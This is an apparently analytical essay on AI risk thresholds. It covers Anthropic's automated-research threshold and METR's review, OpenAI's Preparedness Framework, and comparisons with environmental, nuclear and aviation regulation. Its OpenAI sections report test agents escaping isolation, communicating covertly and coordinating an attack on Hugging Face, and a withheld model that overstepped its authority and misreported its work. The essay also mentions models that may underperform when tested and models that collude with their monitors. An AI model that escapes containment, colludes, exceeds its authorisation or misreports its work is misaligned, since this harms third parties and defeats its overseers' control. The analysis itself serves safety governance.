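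That risk report, published on 14 August, rated the risk from automated research as low. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Anthropic let METR read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. The central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

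In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Using the private report's figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year of work yields 23.6 months of baseline progress, about 11 days short of the 24-month threshold. No existing measure of AI progress is that precise. METR suggested, reasonably, that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

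The reviewers disagreed, though most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. In November, commenting on her colleagues' wider investigation, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it looked as though Anthropic had crossed it by then. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement).

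Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the wider investigation. They found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval corresponds to between 18 and about 34 months of earlier progress in a year, a range that includes the threshold. METR used Anthropic's pace before October 2025 as its baseline, which differs slightly from the policy's definition. The acceleration was clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had built but not released. An evaluator who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed.

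On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares, to declare that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the first was about one model and the second was about the company's trajectory.

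The policy allows for expectations because benchmark scores don't show that progress has sped up until the research behind it is finished. According to Zinner, the first version of Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later Anthropic added that this had already happened.

A threshold that a company can meet by expecting a result depends on forecasts that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly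 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that full disclosure would be commercially damaging and show rivals how to speed up. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

His second reason is somewhat persuasive because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could increase the risk METR was measuring. But Anthropic decided both what METR could publish and whether Anthropic had met its own threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

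It is also unclear which answer suited Anthropic. The amended prospectus offered shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Announcing rapid acceleration might alarm or attract investors, and disclosing a risk in a prospectus protects a company from later complaints that it hid the risk.

Anthropic had already planned what to do once it met the threshold. It aims to record all critical activity in AI development and to use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It also plans security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment, meaning how well they behave as their developers intend. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

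Automated research was the least novel kind of change, an increase in a capability already on Anthropic's list. The existing criterion applied, and its second test covered AI that assists researchers without replacing them. But the procedure fit poorly, because a system card assesses one model at the time of its release, and Anthropic had to assess a trend that ran through several unreleased models and into the future.

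### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks, in an environment it had meant to isolate. The agents escaped, found an unauthorised way to communicate with each other, and coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that hundreds of agents eventually joined in. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated the incident.

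The policy in force was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It sets capability thresholds only for its three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The agents' hacking ability clearly belonged under cybersecurity. OpenAI had also foreseen the escape. Under the High threshold for cybersecurity, it warned that a model that could both hack and act alone for long periods might bypass monitoring or sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other computers). OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

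The framework contains much less about agents that exceed their authority together. The nearest entries are in a second list of "research" categories, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. Another is undermining safeguards, which includes a model colluding with the models meant to oversee it. Neither entry mentions large numbers of agents coordinating.

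OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A break-in at one company is far below that, although an escaped model could go on to do worse. Requiring a risk to be measurable has the same drawback as Anthropic's earlier refusal to list persuasion before it understood it.

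The timing of the framework's requirements probably mattered more than its categories. If a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI must have those safeguards during development only if the model reaches the Critical level. The safeguards in place while a model was being tested therefore depended heavily on how capable OpenAI believed it to be.

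Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The framework's advice is to treat any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. But a threshold can't trigger a safeguard if the developer thinks the model is well below it, and in this case nobody outside OpenAI could have corrected the estimate beforehand.

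This was a new route to a listed harm. OpenAI already had a threshold for cyberattacks, but its safeguards against misuse assumed that the attacker would be a customer, and this attack came from the company's own test. The coordination between agents was closer to an unlisted harm. OpenAI does name loss of control, which describes the incident better, as a risk area in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal obligations. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that OpenAI will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks. As with Anthropic's criteria for cyber risk, the document a company writes for regulators can include a hazard that its main list omits.

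### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that much of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the framework. It also says the company described the changes as a general tightening of standards, not solely a response to the attack. According to Business Today, the attack made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions were too weak.

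When a model reaches the top of a risk scale, the developer needs a longer scale or better plans for handling models at that level. OpenAI had suspected since early August that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and had paused some of the work on it. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

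On 1 September, without first updating its framework, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the existing Critical threshold, and described the necessary safeguards. The threshold, which OpenAI had written more than a year earlier, had still been useful, because the company paused work and ran more tests when the evidence suggested that a model might have reached it.

The escape was a different problem, and OpenAI responded by changing when monitoring applies. Its new monitoring system checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI made it compulsory for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its Sol model. This is still a fixed threshold, but a much more cautious one,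 because staff no longer have to conclude that a particular model is dangerous before they monitor its training.

No new version of the framework seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI still used the old categories and levels when it released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, as passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show. The company's practice had changed faster than its policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage of development, training without live internet access, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe). OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their containment or contact agents they should be isolated from.

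OpenAI now tests its models for the behaviour seen in July, but its thresholds do not cover the results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of unintended communication between agents, and of whether the model obeys restrictions, in its chapter on alignment, separate from the chapter on tracked capabilities. A bad alignment result might well stop a release, but OpenAI has not published a level at which it must.

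### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI faced that situation in late September, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users. Neither is a capability in a tracked category.

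OpenAI held the model back for reasons that no threshold covered, and its other releases suggest that the listed thresholds did not drive the decision. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 17 November, less than two months after holding the model back, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical capabilities, and High for AI self-improvement. It had never before released a model that reached High for self-improvement.

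The framework may still have played an indirect part. A model that reaches a High or Critical level needs safeguards, and one way OpenAI can argue that they are sufficient is to show that the model reliably follows instructions, even vague ones. Evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority would weaken that argument. On this view, the capability threshold made the model's behaviour relevant but set no standard for it. OpenAI's account is too general to show whether this happened. In November it wrote only that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

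OpenAI made this decision itself, and the reasons Bloomberg quotes include no score or limit. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, and reported in the system card that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This sounds close to the second fault OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than the withheld model, and OpenAI had added safeguards by then. But without a stated limit, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had relaxed its standard.

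GPT-6.1 Astra posed a known hazard that had no threshold, much like sycophancy in 2025. Unlike in the sycophancy case, OpenAI was already testing for the hazard by September 2026, by checking whether its models obeyed restrictions. It stopped the release two months after a serious incident. The water agency in Amador County had also measured an effect outside its criteria, but it went ahead.

### Failed criteria or working alarms

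These cases can be read as a failure of fixed criteria. The thresholds gave no warning of the attack on Hugging Face and did not clearly require holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's threshold did apply to the hazard, but in August the company told the public it was below the threshold when its private figures put it within a few per cent of it. Anthropic did not declare the threshold met until November, and by then METR thought it plausible that it had been crossed before mid-July.

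The other reading is that thresholds are alarms that prompt people to look harder but leave the decision to their judgement. Anthropic's record supports this more than it first appears to. Because the company had written down "two years in one", it had to estimate its pace of progress and defend the estimate, and METR could show that the figures were closer to the threshold than the public had been told. The 1.97 figure could be disputed only because the threshold was a number. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity also worked as an alarm for Astra, since OpenAI paused work before it was sure whether Astra had reached it.

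That reading does not fit the attack on Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had already judged the model too weak to need monitoring before the test began, and the company learned of its mistake from the attack. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra does not show the framework acting as an alarm either, unless its rules on safeguards played a larger part than OpenAI has disclosed. The decision shows that a developer can act sensibly without a threshold when it has relevant tests and a recent reason for caution. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have stopped the release in June, before the attack.

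These three cases were chosen because the thresholds fitted badly, so they cannot show how often thresholds fail. Ordinary releases, in which a model stays below every level and causes no serious harm, attract little attention. But the cases suggest that the burden of proof matters as much as the list of hazards. Anthropic's 2025 policy put that burden on the company. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to cyberattack before the July test, it would have needed evidence that the agents were too weak to escape before it could leave them unmonitored, even if it had not predicted that hundreds of them would work together.

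## The argument for common fixed thresholds

Outsiders could have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed if every developer had used one published threshold, fixed before either model existed. The argument for applying such thresholds to novel systems runs as follows:

1. Developers and project sponsors benefit when an evaluator finds that a risk is not significant.
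2. If someone chooses the criteria separately for each case, that interest can influence the choice.
3. Outsiders can compare and audit decisions that follow common criteria fixed in advance.
4. Novel systems should therefore meet the same thresholds as other systems.

### Who gains from a finding of no significance

A developer that finds no significant risk can release its model sooner and spend less on safeguards, just as a Californian builder that finds no significant environmental impact avoids a full environmental impact report. This incentive matters even when both are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model on time is worth $2 billion to its developer but carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing the developer $50 billion and everyone else $500 billion. The release looks profitable to the developer, whose expected loss is $0.5 billion, but everyone else's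 expected loss is $5 billion.

Many experts on AI policy share this concern. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, who come from government, business, universities and civil society, and 111 were AI researchers outside it. The 166 who took part generally agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how people set and apply thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below them.

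Developers also have reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the threat of lawsuits, and OpenAI did hold a model back. But the argument requires only that developers tend to favour lax thresholds, and a company that is careful anyway loses little by accepting a common one. A stronger objection is that the same companies will try to influence the common threshold, since they have much of the data and expertise needed to write it. Survey participants generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. If several groups set a threshold together, a company that wants a lax one at least has to argue for it in front of its critics, before anyone has seen the next model's results.

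### How much room case-by-case criteria leave

An evaluator has most freedom if she chooses the criterion after testing. Suppose that any of five tests could reasonably serve as the criterion for a new hazard, and that a model has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each. The chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97

A developer that picks its criterion afterwards can therefore almost always find a respectable test that its model has passed.

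Writing the criterion down before testing removes this problem even for a tailored threshold, so developers' interest in a favourable finding isn't enough to show that they should all use the same criterion. The argument for a common criterion is that a developer can also choose a lax threshold in advance. Anterola and colleagues argue that a company with weaker or vaguer triggers can release models faster while claiming much the same commitment to safety as its rivals, which puts pressure on them to relax their own triggers.

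Supporters of common thresholds cite an example from April 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models about two weeks apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated it High for cybersecurity, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still choose to take precautions, but only OpenAI had made a written commitment on cyber risk that outsiders could hold it to, even though Anthropic's model was better at the attack.

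Common wording would not be enough to fix this, because a developer could still choose how to interpret it. Anterola and colleagues describe Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 against its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading of the threshold, "many models already" gave significant help to people developing such weapons. It considered that reading a poor match for the risk it had in mind, and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can set aside its literal meaning when a model meets it.

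Anterola and colleagues therefore want developers to share a measurement method as well as a minimum. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also suggests in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the choice of baseline for measuring added risk may benefit from harmonised practice across companies.

### A common minimum for cyberattack

Auditors need thresholds they can test without relying on the developer's judgement. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that companies should publicly report any breach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers had published fuller frameworks, but that some lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

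Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that an outsider could test. A model would cross it by completing the whole 32-step attack even once. Every tester would use the same supporting software and a budget of 100 million tokens, and would state the number of attempts beforehand. The budget matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model could therefore stay below the threshold on a small budget and cross it on a larger one.

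The researchers preferred "at all" to a figure such as 5 per cent because they would have had to defend the exact figure, whereas no model before 2026 had completed the attack even once. To avoid relying on a single lucky attempt, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But the lower end of the interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once (about 0.25 per cent for one success in ten attempts), so a single lucky attempt is still enough to cross the threshold. The number of attempts therefore makes a large difference. A model with a 1 per cent chance of completing the attack on each attempt would have about a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts, and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred. The rule is still much easier to audit than a phrase like "severe scale", provided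 that everyone uses the same number of attempts.

The paper also estimates how much harm such a model could add. It uses a version of its formula for expected harm (attempts × chance of success × loss per success) that counts only the extra attempts AI makes possible. Here *N* is the number of attempts criminals would make in a year without AI, and *q* is the extra attempts as a share of *N*:

added harm = q × N × P × h

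For phishing that steals login details, they assume 80 million attempts a year, 20 per cent more with AI, a 12 per cent chance of success and a loss of $10,000:

0.20 × 80,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Across ten types of attack, the total harm for a model as capable as Mythos Preview comes to $67.9 billion a year under ordinary public access. The researchers then multiply the harm by an exposure factor for each release condition. The factor is 2 for open weights and varies by attacker for restricted access. If only vetted customers can use the model, it is 0.001 for unskilled criminals but 0.09 for state-level attackers, because a state can more easily pose as a legitimate customer.

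| Release condition | Added harm a year, central estimate | If cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
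| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these yearly totals with the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic, although the law applies that figure to a single incident. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of ordinary public access to bring the yearly total for public release below $1 billion. An auditor could test a company's safeguards against such a target if the company disclosed how often banned customers get accounts and how often users defeat the filters.

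But the results are much less certain than the table suggests. The exposure factors are the weakest part of the calculation, and they account for the difference between $39.3 billion with safety filters and $0.32 billion with vetted customers. The estimates also leave out the help AI gives to defenders. The researchers calculate that the total would still be about $31 billion if better defences cancelled three quarters of the harm from the two least sophisticated groups of attackers.

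More fundamentally, the harm estimate does not support putting the threshold where it is. Almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes that require far less than the 32-step attack. By the same method, a model that never completed the attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year under public access. That is some fifty times the $1 billion reference, yet the model would fall below the threshold. The researchers reply that the threshold does not depend on the dollar figures, because the change from no completed attacks to some would matter anyway. That is a fair defence of using the test as a warning, but there is not yet a basis for treating the threshold as a common level of accepted harm.

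### Why biology gets no number

The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are already similar in wording, with each describing help for people with limited expertise or resources. Even so, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to propose a threshold that anyone could apply now.

They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The chance of completing it is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success in the earlier ones:

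P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

AI has so far helped most with information, which matters early in an attack, while physical work and practical skill are the main obstacles later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 1 in 2 chance of planning successfully and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the remaining steps. Even perfect help with planning would only raise the overall chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. A test of planning knowledge therefore cannot measure how close a model is to making an attack likely. The researchers warn that the later obstacles may also shrink as laboratories automate more of their work.

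Nobody can check estimates of these chances against events. There is a long record of cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that experts have to use their judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the likely casualties.

The researchers also found no suitable test, meaning one that covers the whole chain, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has support from more than one organisation. The closest were Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts. The measured improvement was 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be noise. A model might also deliberately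 perform worse if it recognised that it was being tested.

The paper describes a possible future threshold. Experts would make estimates for each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine them. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, the chance of a successful attack at least doubled in the simulation's 90th-percentile result. The increase would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back. Experts have not yet produced these estimates. An evaluator writing a tailored threshold for a single model would need the same estimates, so the lack of evidence is no reason to prefer tailored thresholds.

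### Automated research and the loosest shared standard

For automated AI research, the researchers propose that a model crosses the threshold if it causes progress to run at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They derived this from the companies' existing thresholds. OpenAI's requires five times the 2024 pace for "several months", and Anthropic's requires twice the baseline pace for a year. If "several months" means three, and the baselines are equal, both amount to one extra year of progress:

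(5 − 1) × 3/12 = (2 − 1) × 1 = 1

The pace is the rise in a company's score on an index of benchmarks divided by the time between its models. On Anthropic's version of the index, the score rose by 16 points in the 134 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. This is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, so Mythos Preview fell well short of the fivefold threshold.

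Evaluators have to calculate the trend from a fixed period. If they recalculated it with every new model, a steady acceleration would raise the trend as well, and progress might never seem to break from it. This is a good argument for fixing a threshold before results arrive, and it applies even when evaluators are honest.

The level itself is more doubtful. The researchers chose five times for three months because it is the less demanding of the two standards, so every company had in effect already accepted it. But the two standards are equivalent only over the exact periods they specify. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, without crossing the common threshold. METR measured an acceleration of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, which declared its own threshold met in November 2026.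 That acceleration would fall far short of the proposed minimum.

The proposal lets companies keep stricter thresholds, so Anthropic would not have to give up its own. But a company under commercial pressure could relax its threshold to the common level and describe the result as industry standard. Anterola and colleagues argue for a common minimum because of competitive pressure, and the same pressure makes it risky to set that minimum too low.

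### Limits from nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power and aviation already have common limits on risk, which makes them an obvious model for AI. At the AI Action Summit, representatives of both industries joined AI developers and safety researchers to discuss the comparison. According to the OECD, participants saw two obstacles to setting similar limits for AI: frontier systems change constantly and have little history of accidents, and they are general-purpose, so their potential risks are hard to estimate.

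Even aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take a long time to confirm from experience alone. It would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below the limit. Engineers can also test individual parts, because they know what an aircraft is for and how it will fly. AI has no unit of use like a flight-hour, since a million hours of drafting letters is little evidence of what a model will do in an hour of probing a computer network.

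Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. They are right that regulators need not wait for decades of data. But a reactor has one main purpose, and its designers could study in advance how it might release radiation. The nuclear example is therefore a better response to concerns about novelty than to concerns about general-purpose systems.

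Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it, and that experts may fall into groupthink about which risks matter. Common thresholds could make groupthink more damaging, because a hazard left out of a shared list is left out for every developer. If each developer keeps its own list, one may notice a hazard that the others have missed. The OECD published these as participants' views, not as its official position.

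Experts agree more on what a good threshold would be like than on where to set one. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted thresholds to be justified but did not agree on how to justify particular ones. They were also divided over the number of levels and the role of training compute, although they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Some doubted that thresholds suit advanced AI at all. The survey did not ask about this directly, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have implied that thresholds are desirable, so it is weak evidence that experts support using them.

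Narrower subjects may be easier to standardise. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens the Forum's scale to the system security specialists use to rate software flaws. The scale gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, based on factors such as the capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Companies could then compare reports without first agreeing on how severe a jailbreak must be to stop a release. But the scale's baseline shifts as models improve, so the same jailbreak could presumably score lower a year later.

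### At least these thresholds, or only these

The conclusion that novel systems should meet the same thresholds as others could mean that they must meet at least those thresholds, or that they need to meet only those. Anterola and colleagues mean the first. Some reformers of environmental review in California want something closer to the second.

Legal Planet's *Reforming CEQA Part 4*, from a 2026 blog series on environmental law, proposes an exclusive list of the effects that agencies must consider. The list would keep most of the familiar categories, including air quality, biological resources, hazardous materials, water, noise and climate change. It would drop others, such as aesthetics, recreation, public services and housing, on the grounds that some are only loosely environmental, some are covered by other laws, and some produce endless disputes over method. Builders would no longer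 have to defend projects against claims about parking or urban decay. An earlier post in the series proposed that a single state agency set clear, binding standards for review.

This would make review more predictable, and officials have known about most of the excluded topics for decades. Leaving out a known effect because another law deals with it is a policy choice that people can debate openly, unlike leaving out an effect because nobody has discovered it yet.

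A California initiative known as BACA would require agencies to evaluate a project's impacts by its compliance with existing laws and established thresholds of significance, according to *CEQA Reforms*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. This resembles the guideline that a court struck down in 2002 because it conflicted with the California Environmental Quality Act. A new law could remove the conflict by changing the act, but officials could still be unable to act on good evidence of serious harm.

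Senator Kelly Seyarto's SB 231, introduced in January 2025, was more modest. The first version would have added thresholds to the state's Guidelines as best practices. By March, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 231* (2025) would have required only an advisory document suggesting thresholds for greenhouse gases and noise, due by July 2027. The suggested thresholds could differ between rural and urban areas or between air districts, and agencies could choose whether to adopt them. FastDemocracy's *SB 231* records that a committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025, and CalMatters' *SB 231* lists it as failing on 2 February 2026.

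Thresholds fixed in advance can also protect sponsors from changes made partway through a review. The California State Senate's *SB 232 CEQA Modeling Lock-in Study* cites a 2024 Little Hoover Commission report, which found that case law requires agencies to use the most up-to-date thresholds and models available, so a sponsor may pay for a study and then have to redo it. However, the longer a sponsor can keep an old baseline, the weaker the evidence a favourable result provides, as the outdated forecast at Newhall Ranch showed.

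### What an exclusive list does with a later discovery

The Legal Planet proposal accepts that environmental review should be a backstop against new harms, and offers two ways for an exclusive list to provide one. First, the designated state agency could add categories, though only the legislature could remove the original ones. Second, the existing categories are broad enough to cover some new harms. For example, PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals that regulators came to see as hazardous long after companies began using them, would count as a hazardous material without any change to the list.

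Adding a category can take years, as it did for greenhouse gases and wildfire. Under an exclusive list with no climate category, agencies could have ignored emissions in the meantime and approved long-lasting buildings and roads on that basis. The Legal Planet proposal doesn't list wildfire among the categories it would keep or those it would drop, so someone would have to decide whether it falls under "hazards".

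The proposal would also stop automatically requiring a full report when a project's effects are individually limited but "cumulatively considerable", on the grounds that the phrase is too vague. This would make little difference for climate change, which now has its own category. But the next hazard to which each project adds very little would not automatically trigger a full report until the agency gave it a category.

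With PFAS, an official would know which category to check but might not have a threshold to apply. If the standard limits only listed chemicals, an unlisted chemical passes at any level. The proposal itself assumes that the authorities will first add PFAS to the list of hazardous materials. Someone has to study a chemical, agree that it is harmful and set a limit, and an exclusive rule prevents officials from acting on good evidence in the meantime. Water would likewise remain a category, but a binding standard would have protected the streams in Amador County only if its drafters had thought of the loss of summer flow.

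If developers applied the same rule to AI, the launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would count as a correct decision, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI later treated the missing test as a mistake. The three premises about developers' interests and outside audits are good reasons to make every novel system meet the common thresholds, but they do not justify ignoring evidence of a hazard that those thresholds do not cover.

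Some fixed thresholds cover new sources of harm. The Legal Planet proposal points out that a limit on the total amount of a pollutant in the air applies to every source, including those invented after regulators set the limit. A cap on the total harm from AI would have the same advantage, but it would be harder to measure. Regulators can measure air pollution directly, whereas even the estimates of cybercrime losses are too rough to reveal the billions of dollars of harm that a new model might add.

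## The argument for case-specific thresholds, and how one is built

Since nobody can measure the total harm from a new AI model directly, evaluators rely on narrower criteria, and those may miss what is new about the model. The argument for a case-specific threshold starts from this problem and has four steps:

1. A criterion measures only the effect that its authors had in mind.
2. A novel system's main effect may be a different one.
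3. Passing the existing criteria therefore does not show that the system's risk is acceptable.
4. The evaluator must therefore define a threshold for that system.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is slightly too strong, because some tests give indirect evidence about effects they weren't designed to measure. A model that cannot write a working program or follow a plan for ten minutes will probably fail at most dangerous tasks, including ones that nobody has listed. But results from ability tests are poor evidence about a model's tendencies. OpenAI could not have inferred from GPT-4o's good results how much the model would flatter people.

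The second premise is true of every new system, since any system may have an effect that nobody expected. If that possibility were enough to require a new threshold, no evaluation would ever end. An evaluator needs a specific reason to think the old criteria have missed something, such as a property that sets the new system apart from earlier ones. The engineered bacteria had two such properties, greater genetic stability and a better ability to compete.

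In a more recent example, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The researchers conclude that a complex attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. These cases would have given an evaluator good reason to look beyond criteria that assumed only experts could mount complex attacks.

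The third step follows from the first two, but it shows only that the evaluator does not yet know whether the risk is acceptable. The fourth does not follow, because there are at least three other ways to handle an effect the criteria leave out.

One option is to add the effect to the standard list, so that every later system faces the same test. This is often the best long-term answer. But someone still has to choose a level for the new entry, and the first system to show the effect may be the only source of evidence about it. The new standard threshold may then be the same as a tailored one, except that later systems must also meet it. Lists also change slowly, and a developer may have to decide about a release within weeks.

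Another approach is to state criteria as outcomes. Jackson and colleagues single out Meta's framework for doing this, and one of its outcomes is widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams. A model could cause that damage by winning the trust of thousands of victims over several weeks, without finding any software flaws, so Meta's wording covers a route that a hacking threshold would miss. To test for the outcome, though, Meta has to name a scenario and the abilities that would make it possible, which here include long-term planning and the use of web tools. If a new model could cause the same damage in another way, someone would have to write another scenario and find another test.

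The evaluator could also judge the effect without a threshold and give her reasons, as the courts asked the agencies responsible for the Amador pipeline and the engineered bacteria to do. That works for a single decision, but a developer who releases a model every few weeks can relax an unstated standard without anyone noticing.

The conclusion should therefore be weaker than the fourth step. Someone must judge the new effect against a stated level of acceptable risk and find a measurable sign that this particular system has reached that level.

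### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

Most industries with risk thresholds use them directly. A company estimates the risk of an activity, compares it with the limit, and adds safeguards if the estimate is too high. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI developers use them mainly indirectly, to work out which capabilities should trigger safeguards. Their method has three steps: set the risk threshold, model the routes to harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

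Setting the threshold involves deciding which harms it covers. The US aerospace industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old total of 90. A narrow threshold should be stricter than a broad one because it covers only part of the risk. This matters especially for tailored thresholds. If a developer gave each newly discovered hazard its own allowance of $100 million in expected harm, ten discoveries would raise the accepted total to $1 billion, even though no existing threshold had changed. Taking the allowance for each new hazard out of a fixed total would be safer.

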